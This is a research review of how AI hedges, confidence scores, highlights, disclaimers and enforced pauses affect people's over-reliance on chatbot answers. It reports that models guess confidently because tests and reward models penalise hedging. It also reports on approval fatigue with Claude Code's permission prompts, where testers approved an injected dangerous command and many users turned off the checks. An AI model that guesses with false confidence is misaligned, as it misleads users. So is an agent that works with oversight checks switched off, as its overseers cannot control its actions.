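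In this experiment, people without the AI were more accurate than those who had it, even when it hedged, because they mostly searched the web and never saw the AI's wrong answers. A model that is right more than half the time would compare better.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that "I'm not sure" works but "It's not clear" doesn't. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, they found no significant difference in accuracy or in how often people agreed with the AI. However, people shown the first-person hedges wanted to use the system significantly less.

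The impersonal hedge also had a large effect on how people responded to the answers that contained it. People who saw impersonal hedges accepted 67% of wrong answers without a hedge and 52% of those with one, but they also rejected 17% of right answers with a hedge, compared with 5% of those without. Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 48% and increased rejection of right answers by only three or four percentage points.

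People who saw first-person hedges were more wary of unhedged answers, accepting 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% among people who never saw a hedge. "I'm not sure" may have made people doubt the whole system, while "It's not clear" may have made them doubt only a single answer. Participants' explanations fit this reading. Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limitations (21% vs. 7%), while those who saw impersonal ones more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

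These results suggest that hedging every answer would be a poor default for an accurate model. If the rates for impersonal hedges held elsewhere, a hedge would improve people's accuracy on average only when the answer had less than about a 57% chance of being right. Above that, people would lose more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. A hedge that appeared mainly on wrong answers should do better than the random ones Kim and colleagues tested.

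Some of Kim and colleagues' participants treated the hedge as a reason to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Biswas and Lin found a much weaker link in everyday conversations. Kim and colleagues put the hedge at the start of the answer and asked people to find the truth, whereas everyday users may skim past a "might" in the fourth paragraph or not care enough to check.

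### How do people read an answer without a hedge?

In 2023, popular models rarely expressed doubt unless the user asked them to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic on 284 multiple-choice questions. With a basic prompt, only about 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, most models expressed certainty more often than doubt. The answers that sounded certain were wrong 47% of the time.

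The models' hedges still carried some information. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that sounded certain and 25% for random guessing. Users therefore had reason to doubt hedged answers more, but they would still have been wrong almost half the time if they had accepted every answer that sounded certain.

Zhou and colleagues then showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening sounded certain, and about as often when it was a plain statement such as "The answer is…". They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. People therefore seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one. The experiment probably exaggerates how much wording matters in ordinary use, because participants couldn't see the answers themselves and had little else to go on.

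People can also learn how far to trust a model's wording. In each of three further versions of the game, 25 new participants played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether they had chosen correctly. When the AI sounded certain only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants chose correctly 97% of the time.

In another version, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and then behaved perfectly. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in those early rounds and only 86% afterwards. When the AI instead hedged five right answers early on, participants did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably raised the scores. Still, participants recovered more fully when the AI had hedged right answers than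 when it had sounded certain about wrong ones. If the same is true of real products, an overconfident default could keep causing errors even after the developer fixed it.

### Why do models guess?

Many tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a model can gain points by guessing but never lose any. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that this gives models, and the labs that train them, an incentive to attempt every question.

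A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer only when its confidence *p* is higher than some threshold *t*. The test can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

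If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. With no penalty, *t* is 0 and any guess is worth making. The rule works only if the model's confidence is reasonably well calibrated, since a model that is wrongly 90% confident about everything will still answer everything.

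In the experiment on medical questions, seeing a right AI answer raised participants' accuracy by 10.6 percentage points compared with having no AI, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 31.7 points. A wrong answer did about three times as much harm as a right one did good, which suggests that a threshold of roughly 75% might suit these participants, who could search the web instead. Someone with no other source would lose more when the model abstained and would want a lower threshold, as would someone asking for ideas rather than facts.

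Training on human preferences can also discourage hedging. Many developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Zhou and colleagues examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Yet in the human choices behind the model, hedges appeared in almost as many of the preferred texts (4.47%) as the rejected ones (5.02%), so training may have turned raters' slight dislike of hedges into a strong penalty.

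Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after this kind of training. The earlier versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the later versions expressed certainty more often. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so developers have since had time to change their data and tests. Artificial Analysis now counts avoiding guesses separately in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 5% against 10% for accuracy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

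### How often do leading models guess now?

Some newer models abstain far more often than others. Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of hard factual questions in subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

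The table combines figures from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort level is how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Model and effort level | Month | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% |
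| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November 2026 | 59% |

A user who switches between these products therefore can't assume that an answer given without a caveat is equally reliable in each. On questions it can't answer correctly, Argon almost always declines to answer, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

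Newer models don't always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, and Carbon guesses more than its predecessor, Argon. More reasoning doesn't guarantee more caution either, since Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort.

A guess rate of 59% is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gets three wrong and declines two, its guess rate is 60% but only 3% of its responses are wrong. This may partly explain why developers' own figures can look so different. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Both figures are far below Artificial Analysis' 50%, which is unlikely to measure the same thing.

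A low guess rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Argon's result is more impressive because it answered about 48% of the questions correctly and only about 2% incorrectly. Argon could evidently tell many of the questions it knew from those it didn't, so the first step in the chain is possible. The test doesn't show how many of the declined questions Argon would have answered correctly.

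Whether a model's caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The next table shows four models' scores on the same test with different penalties for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The scores for a three-point penalty and the 65 for Claude Opus 5.5 are estimates from Artificial Analysis's published figures and could be off by a few points.

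| Model | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 67 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 54 | 45 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Opus 5.5 scores higher than both Gemini models when there is no penalty, but far lower when the penalty is three points (the 75% threshold). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 stays near the top in every column because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. At the highest penalty, Fable and Carbon score about the same, because Fable answers more questions correctly and Carbon guesses less often.

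The last column doesn't predict how the models would behave under a three-point penalty, because they might abstain more if they were told about it. The questions are also deliberately hard and test what a model remembers, so a product that searches the web would have less need to guess. The guess rate measures abstention rather than hedging, so it doesn't show whether 2026 models match their hedges to their confidence any better than the models Yona and colleagues tested.

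### Do users dislike hedging and abstention?

Companies have a commercial reason not to make hedging the default if users dislike it. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges reduced mistakes, but they also lowered people's average desire to use the system from 3.25 out of 5 without hedges to 2.91. One participant called the AI "very non-committal in its answers".

However, the dislike seems to depend on wording and frequency. Participants rated their desire to use the system at 3.36 with impersonal hedges, about the same as with no hedges. Trustworthiness ratings hardly changed with either kind of hedge. The hedges also appeared on a random half of the answers, including many correct ones. A more accurate model would need fewer hedges, and users might resent them less if they were usually justified.

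Abstention leaves users with more work, because they get no answer. On Artificial Analysis' test, Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer. For someone who can look the answer up, getting none may be better than getting a confident mistake. On the questions that the AI got wrong in the medical experiment, people without AI were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw first-person hedges were right 47.8% of the time. If the AI had declined exactly those questions, participants might have done better than they did with hedges. But when the AI was right, people who saw its answers did better than people without it, so declining the questions it got right would have made them less accurate.

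A model can also give a less specific answer that it is more sure of, such as a decade instead of a year. Yona and colleagues told models to do this when they were unsure of the details, but it did not make the models' wording match their confidence any better. A hedged guess gives the user a possible answer and a reason to check it. Someone who needs a drug dose might prefer that the model decline, while someone settling a bet might prefer the guess. A model that requires the same confidence before answering either question will serve one of these users badly. It could instead take the stakes into account or let the user set how sure it must be.

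## Do confidence scores and coloured highlights help?

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" usually covers a whole answer, and people read it in different ways. A product could instead show its confidence as a percentage, or colour the parts of the answer most likely to be wrong. In one experiment, coloured highlights doubled the share of people who avoided the AI's mistake. In another, they made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. Whether percentages or highlights help depends largely on what the underlying score measures, which users can rarely tell from the screen.

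### How does a product produce a score?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The simplest score uses the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, calculated the uncertainty of each word as

1 − exp(average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability of each token in the word. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, its uncertainty is about 35%.

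This score measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. If "car" and "vehicle" would both fit, each gets a lower probability, even though the choice doesn't affect the meaning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as confusing variation in language with uncertainty about meaning. Training can also make the probabilities less useful. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) compared scoring methods across 20 models and found token probabilities largely uninformative, which it attributes to training models to follow instructions.

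Another method uses the agreement between repeated answers, as Yona and colleagues did. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a score that ignores differences in wording. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates

−Σ *p* ln *p*,

where, in a simple version, *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give the same date, the score is 0. If five give one date and five another, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The score can reveal arbitrary mistakes but not consistent ones. Agreement between answers was a reliable signal in the 20-model comparison, but ten answers also cost about ten times as much to generate as one.

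A product can also ask a model to rate the finished answer, using either the model that wrote it or a second one, perhaps with web access. The model may give a percentage. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes another method, in which the model labels the answer "True" or "False" and the probability of "True" becomes the score. Either score measures the rating model's assessment, so a second model may give a false answer a high score if it has learned the same falsehood.

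### Red and green numbers in AI search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 51 people used an AI search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 39 used an ordinary search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The researchers included a Toyota 4Runner in the last of the five choices because the AI often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

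| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the hard choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the hard choice, 27 people received a wrong answer from the AI, and all 27 followed it without searching again to check. The 24 who chose correctly had received correct figures, in some cases because they had worded the question differently or split it into several searches. The 47% therefore reflects how people phrased their searches, not how many caught the error. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable.

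The second experiment tested whether colour would help. All 120 participants used AI search and made three choices, the last of which was hard. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red measurements, with the others in green. Spatharioti and colleagues used the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5.

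| | No highlights | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the hard choice | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average searches on the hard choice | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reliability rating, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Experience rating, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Accuracy on the easy choices was similar in all three groups. According to the paper's summary, highlights improved accuracy "without affecting other outcomes", but the appendix shows that people with highlights searched more and took longer on the hard choice. This extra effort was useful, since people found the mistake mostly through the extra searches. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, though two came close (p = 0.06), and a larger experiment might have found that people liked the highlights less.

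The set-up also favoured the highlights. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first on the hard choice. Red therefore tended to appear where the figures were wrong, and a second search tended to return the right ones. In an ordinary product, a wrong figure may be marked green, and searching again may produce the same mistake. The experiment is good evidence that people act on accurate warnings, but not that token probabilities usually provide them. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong vehicle.

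### Which words should a product highlight?

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. They gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed suggestion from OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the least probable tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

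To find the tokens people would edit, Vasconcelos and colleagues had first asked nine other programmers to fix the same suggestions. Six of them worked on each task, and the researchers highlighted any token that at least four had changed. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
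| Tests the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones. The differences in test results could have been due to chance.

One task shows why the two methods differed. Codex's code for converting numbers to base 7 added an unwanted zero to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero, while the probability-based method highlighted words such as "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct. Code can often continue in several valid ways, so a correct token may still have a low probability. One programmer said of the probability-based highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

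The programmers' edits support this. They changed 65% of the tokens marked by edit-based highlights, compared with 47% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. They changed 26% of improbable tokens when these were highlighted and 23% when they were not, so colour alone did little to change what they edited.

The edit-based highlights nearly gave away where the errors were, because they showed where other people had already fixed the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps from records of past users. It would also tend to miss any error that most users miss. Deleting the zero made the base 7 code pass every test, but the code still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted code with that fault, as did similar shares of the others. Microsoft's design guidance page *Visual uncertainty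 highlighting* uses edit-based highlights as an example. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with a product's actual users.

Highlighting improbable words did no better in ordinary text. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people in the US eight hard medical questions and answers, half of which were wrong, from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. One group saw no scores. The other groups saw the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer, a similar estimate for each step of its reasoning, or red shading on improbable words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

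| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No type of score significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unshaded words looked approved. Scores for each step didn't raise agreement, but people who saw them searched the web on about 25% of questions instead of 34%. Some people may have treated the detailed scores as a substitute for checking.

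Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good scores, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which often give wrong answers high confidence. Their word shading used token probabilities, as the red and green numbers did, but the researchers did not arrange for the red to fall on the errors.

People may still like such highlights. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reported that people trusted answers more, and found them easier to check, when every phrase was coloured according to a factuality score. But Li and Aral's green and orange highlights lowered trust, mainly in answers that had only orange ones.

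### What does "85% confident" mean?

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than a colour. In interviews about chatbot designs that displayed figures such as 85%, Warren and colleagues found several interpretations among eight people. Some thought the figure was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

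Each of these meanings would lead a user to act differently. If 85% of the statements in a 20-statement answer are accurate, three are false and the user should look for them. If there is an 85% chance that the whole answer is right, it probably contains no errors. If the chatbot has already verified everything, checking again may seem pointless. Most interviewees still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact.

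Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday information. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers. This could mean that people would use a score if the product displayed one by default. It could also mean that they value scores less than they say, or doubt the ones a chatbot would give.

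For their experiment with 5,151 US adults, Warren and colleagues showed each person one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator, while the rest saw one of five:

- a label for high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a more prominent bubble with the same information as the label
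- icons for the sources
- source icons with wording that sounded either sure or doubtful.

Among people who saw a confidence signal, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The level of confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, even though one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. So people had difficulty spotting the errors, and a low-confidence signal did little to make them suspicious.

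Of the indicator types, plain confidence labels produced the highest trust and percentages the lowest. These differences were small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Correctness then explained nearly half of the variation in trust.

The experiment was a weak test of whether confidence scores are useful. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so following the signal would have been no better than ignoring it. Participants also saw only one static screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the indicator and no chance to learn whether it was reliable.

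### Can people learn to read a score?

With practice, people can learn how well an AI's confidence score predicts whether it is right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, with its confidence score as the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each judgement whether they were correct. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

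| The AI's scores were | First 10 judgements | Last 10 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People eventually did as well with scores that were consistently too high or too low as with accurate ones. So a badly calibrated score can still be useful if it is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well.

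Li and Steyvers modelled how people convert the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in its score. The model adjusts both after each result. The average starting values were about 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. Someone with these values would treat a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI is right, and a score of 30% as about a 50% chance. Individuals varied widely, but this tendency to treat low scores as higher than they are may help explain why low confidence lowered the ratings so little in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

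Participants had 50 immediate corrections to learn from, which users of a real product rarely get. Jones and colleagues found that, without feedback, people may keep following an unreliable assistant. A programmer may get feedback when code fails to run, but someone who asks about a medicine may never find out that the answer was wrong.

### What separates the signals that worked?

The signals that helped differed most clearly from the others in how well they picked out errors. The red numbers that helped car buyers mostly marked wrong figures, and the edit-based highlights mostly marked faulty code. Signals based on improbable words marked too much correct output or left errors unmarked.

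Useful highlighting becomes harder as models improve. Suppose a highlighter marks 80% of wrong statements and 20% of right ones. If 50 out of 100 statements are wrong, it marks 40 wrong ones and 10 right ones, so 80% of its warnings are justified. If only five are wrong, it marks four wrong ones and 19 right ones, so only 17% are justified. Users who checked every warning would waste most of their effort, and might soon stop checking. Experiments in which the AI is wrong half the time can therefore make a highlighter seem more useful than it would be in everyday use. False alarms can also lead people to reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

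The successful signals also pointed to something small that people could check quickly. Car buyers could search for a measurement again, and programmers could run their code. With a score for a whole answer, the user still has to work out which part is doubtful and what to do about it.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested how much this kind of guidance adds. They asked 18 people to check two long AI answers, with at most five checks per answer. In one answer, every sentence had a label for low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens system ranked doubtful phrases, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. Both versions used the same method to score text, but U-Lens also looked for doubtful connections between statements.

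With the plain labels, people spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on error-free text, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished in 22 minutes with U-Lens, instead of 29. Their judgements about what they checked were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

More guidance can also narrow people's attention. Six participants worried that following the system's suggestions broke up their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Readers could then miss an unmarked error more easily than if there had been no highlights. Before turning highlights on by default, a company would need to know how many errors they leave unmarked and how many of their warnings are false.

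## Do warnings and enforced pauses reduce over-reliance?

Highlights are meant to show users which parts of an answer to doubt. A product can also warn users to be careful with every answer, or add friction, which is a step, delay or limit meant to make them stop and think before they can use one. These measures range from a line of text that users can ignore to a chatbot that only asks questions. Warnings and friction can both lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but people sometimes reject more right answers too, and they pay less attention to warnings that keep appearing.

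### Standing disclaimers

A standing disclaimer shows the same warning on every answer. It takes almost no time to read, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it can help only by prompting people to think again or check.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer against two other designs with 400 people in the US. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often.

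One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the model's less probable words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw advice that supported an answer without stating it, so in the jar task they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

| Advice | LSAT over-reliance | LSAT under-reliance | Jar over-reliance | Jar under-reliance |
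|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| With highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| With the answer left out | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. In the jar task, any move towards the advice counts as reliance.

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only design with lower rates of both errors than ordinary advice. Bo and colleagues also divided the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant improvement in 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

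Leaving out the answer had the clearest drawback. In the jar task, it reduced over-reliance by 28 percentage points but raised under-reliance by 24, which would do more harm than good if the advice were usually right. People who were satisfied with their own estimate may not have thought the calculation worth doing. Highlighting had a similar pattern on the LSAT questions, although the rise in under-reliance was not statistically significant. None of the designs significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

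The disclaimer also had the smallest effect on how long people spent on the advice. In the jar task, leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Participants rated all three designs less helpful than ordinary advice, but only highlighting also made them rate the advice as less accurate.

### Do chatbots still attach medical disclaimers?

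Chatbots often tell people to see a doctor, but people can't judge from this advice how reliable the answer is. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real questions from patients seeking advice about undiagnosed symptoms to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional.

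The models gave stronger advice when the symptoms were more urgent. About 88–89% of the answers from GPT-4o, Claude and Grok explicitly told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently, compared with 74% of DeepSeek's. Reis and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample ranged from moderate to substantial.

The 97% doesn't show how often answers included a statement of the model's limits. Reis and colleagues put each answer in the highest category it reached, and "see your GP" ranked above "I am not a doctor". An answer with only "see your GP" therefore counted the same as one with both statements. A patient could follow the advice to see a doctor and still believe a wrong explanation of their symptoms in the meantime.

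Whether an answer includes a disclaimer can also depend on whether the question includes an image. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert included disclaimers in at least 84% of their text answers but in none of their image answers. Each model answered only five image questions, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

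Disclaimers would be more useful if they appeared mainly on risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested for this pattern with ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case contained a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with how often they were potentially harmful. Ten cases are too few to rule out a relationship, but if there is none, patients would be no safer trusting answers without disclaimers more than answers with them.

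Because these three studies examined only what the models wrote, they show how common disclaimers are but not whether disclaimers prevent patients from acting on bad advice.

### What happens when warnings keep appearing?

People tend to respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which is called habituation. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and half of them finished within ten minutes. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the disclaimer's effect may not last, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally.

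Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to show warnings much more often, because by default it required approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure does not measure over-reliance.

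To measure how well people caught dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, an over-reliance rate of 86.4%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

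The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Habituation also can't fully explain why testers approved the dangerous command, since about 83% did so even early in a session. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

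People seem to examine some approval requests more closely than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably appear less often and cover decisions that users care about more. But users may also reject a sound plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't show how well they catch mistakes.

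At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The company had a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions, since it also promotes the change as a way to let Claude work longer without supervision.

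Warnings might stay effective longer if they appeared less often or changed with the situation. Bo and colleagues suggest varying how disclaimers appear in a conversation, or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Welzel and Vincent built a writing screen that continuously measured how much of the AI's text the user had adopted. In a trial with four people, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. The trial was too small to show whether they would keep paying attention, and it didn't test whether they would catch mistakes.

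### Making people wait or answer first

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty first judgement. These are cognitive forcing functions, steps that make someone think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice, and many later studies build on its experiment.

In one study, 199 people in the US looked at photos of meals. They had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for one with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

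In the two ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and one of these designs also displayed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. There were three forcing designs:

- participants had to click a button to see the suggestion
- participants had to wait 30 seconds for it
- participants had to give their own answer first and could then change it.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
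|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people without AI.

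The forcing designs barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that they made people less accurate when the AI was right. On the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often. That alone should have raised the overall average by almost five points, but it rose by only one. This implies that when the AI was right, people's success rate fell from about 72% to about 67%. These are rough estimates from rounded averages.

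The effect was also weaker when participants had to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. They accepted the AI's whole wrong suggestion 26% of the time with the forcing designs and 30% with the ordinary ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. They got the whole answer right 9% of the time with the forcing designs and 3% with the ordinary ones, a significant improvement.

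Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment can't show whether a 30-second delay works better or worse than requiring people to answer first. Results with the confidence figure also didn't differ significantly from results with the explanation alone.

#### Low ratings and unequal benefits

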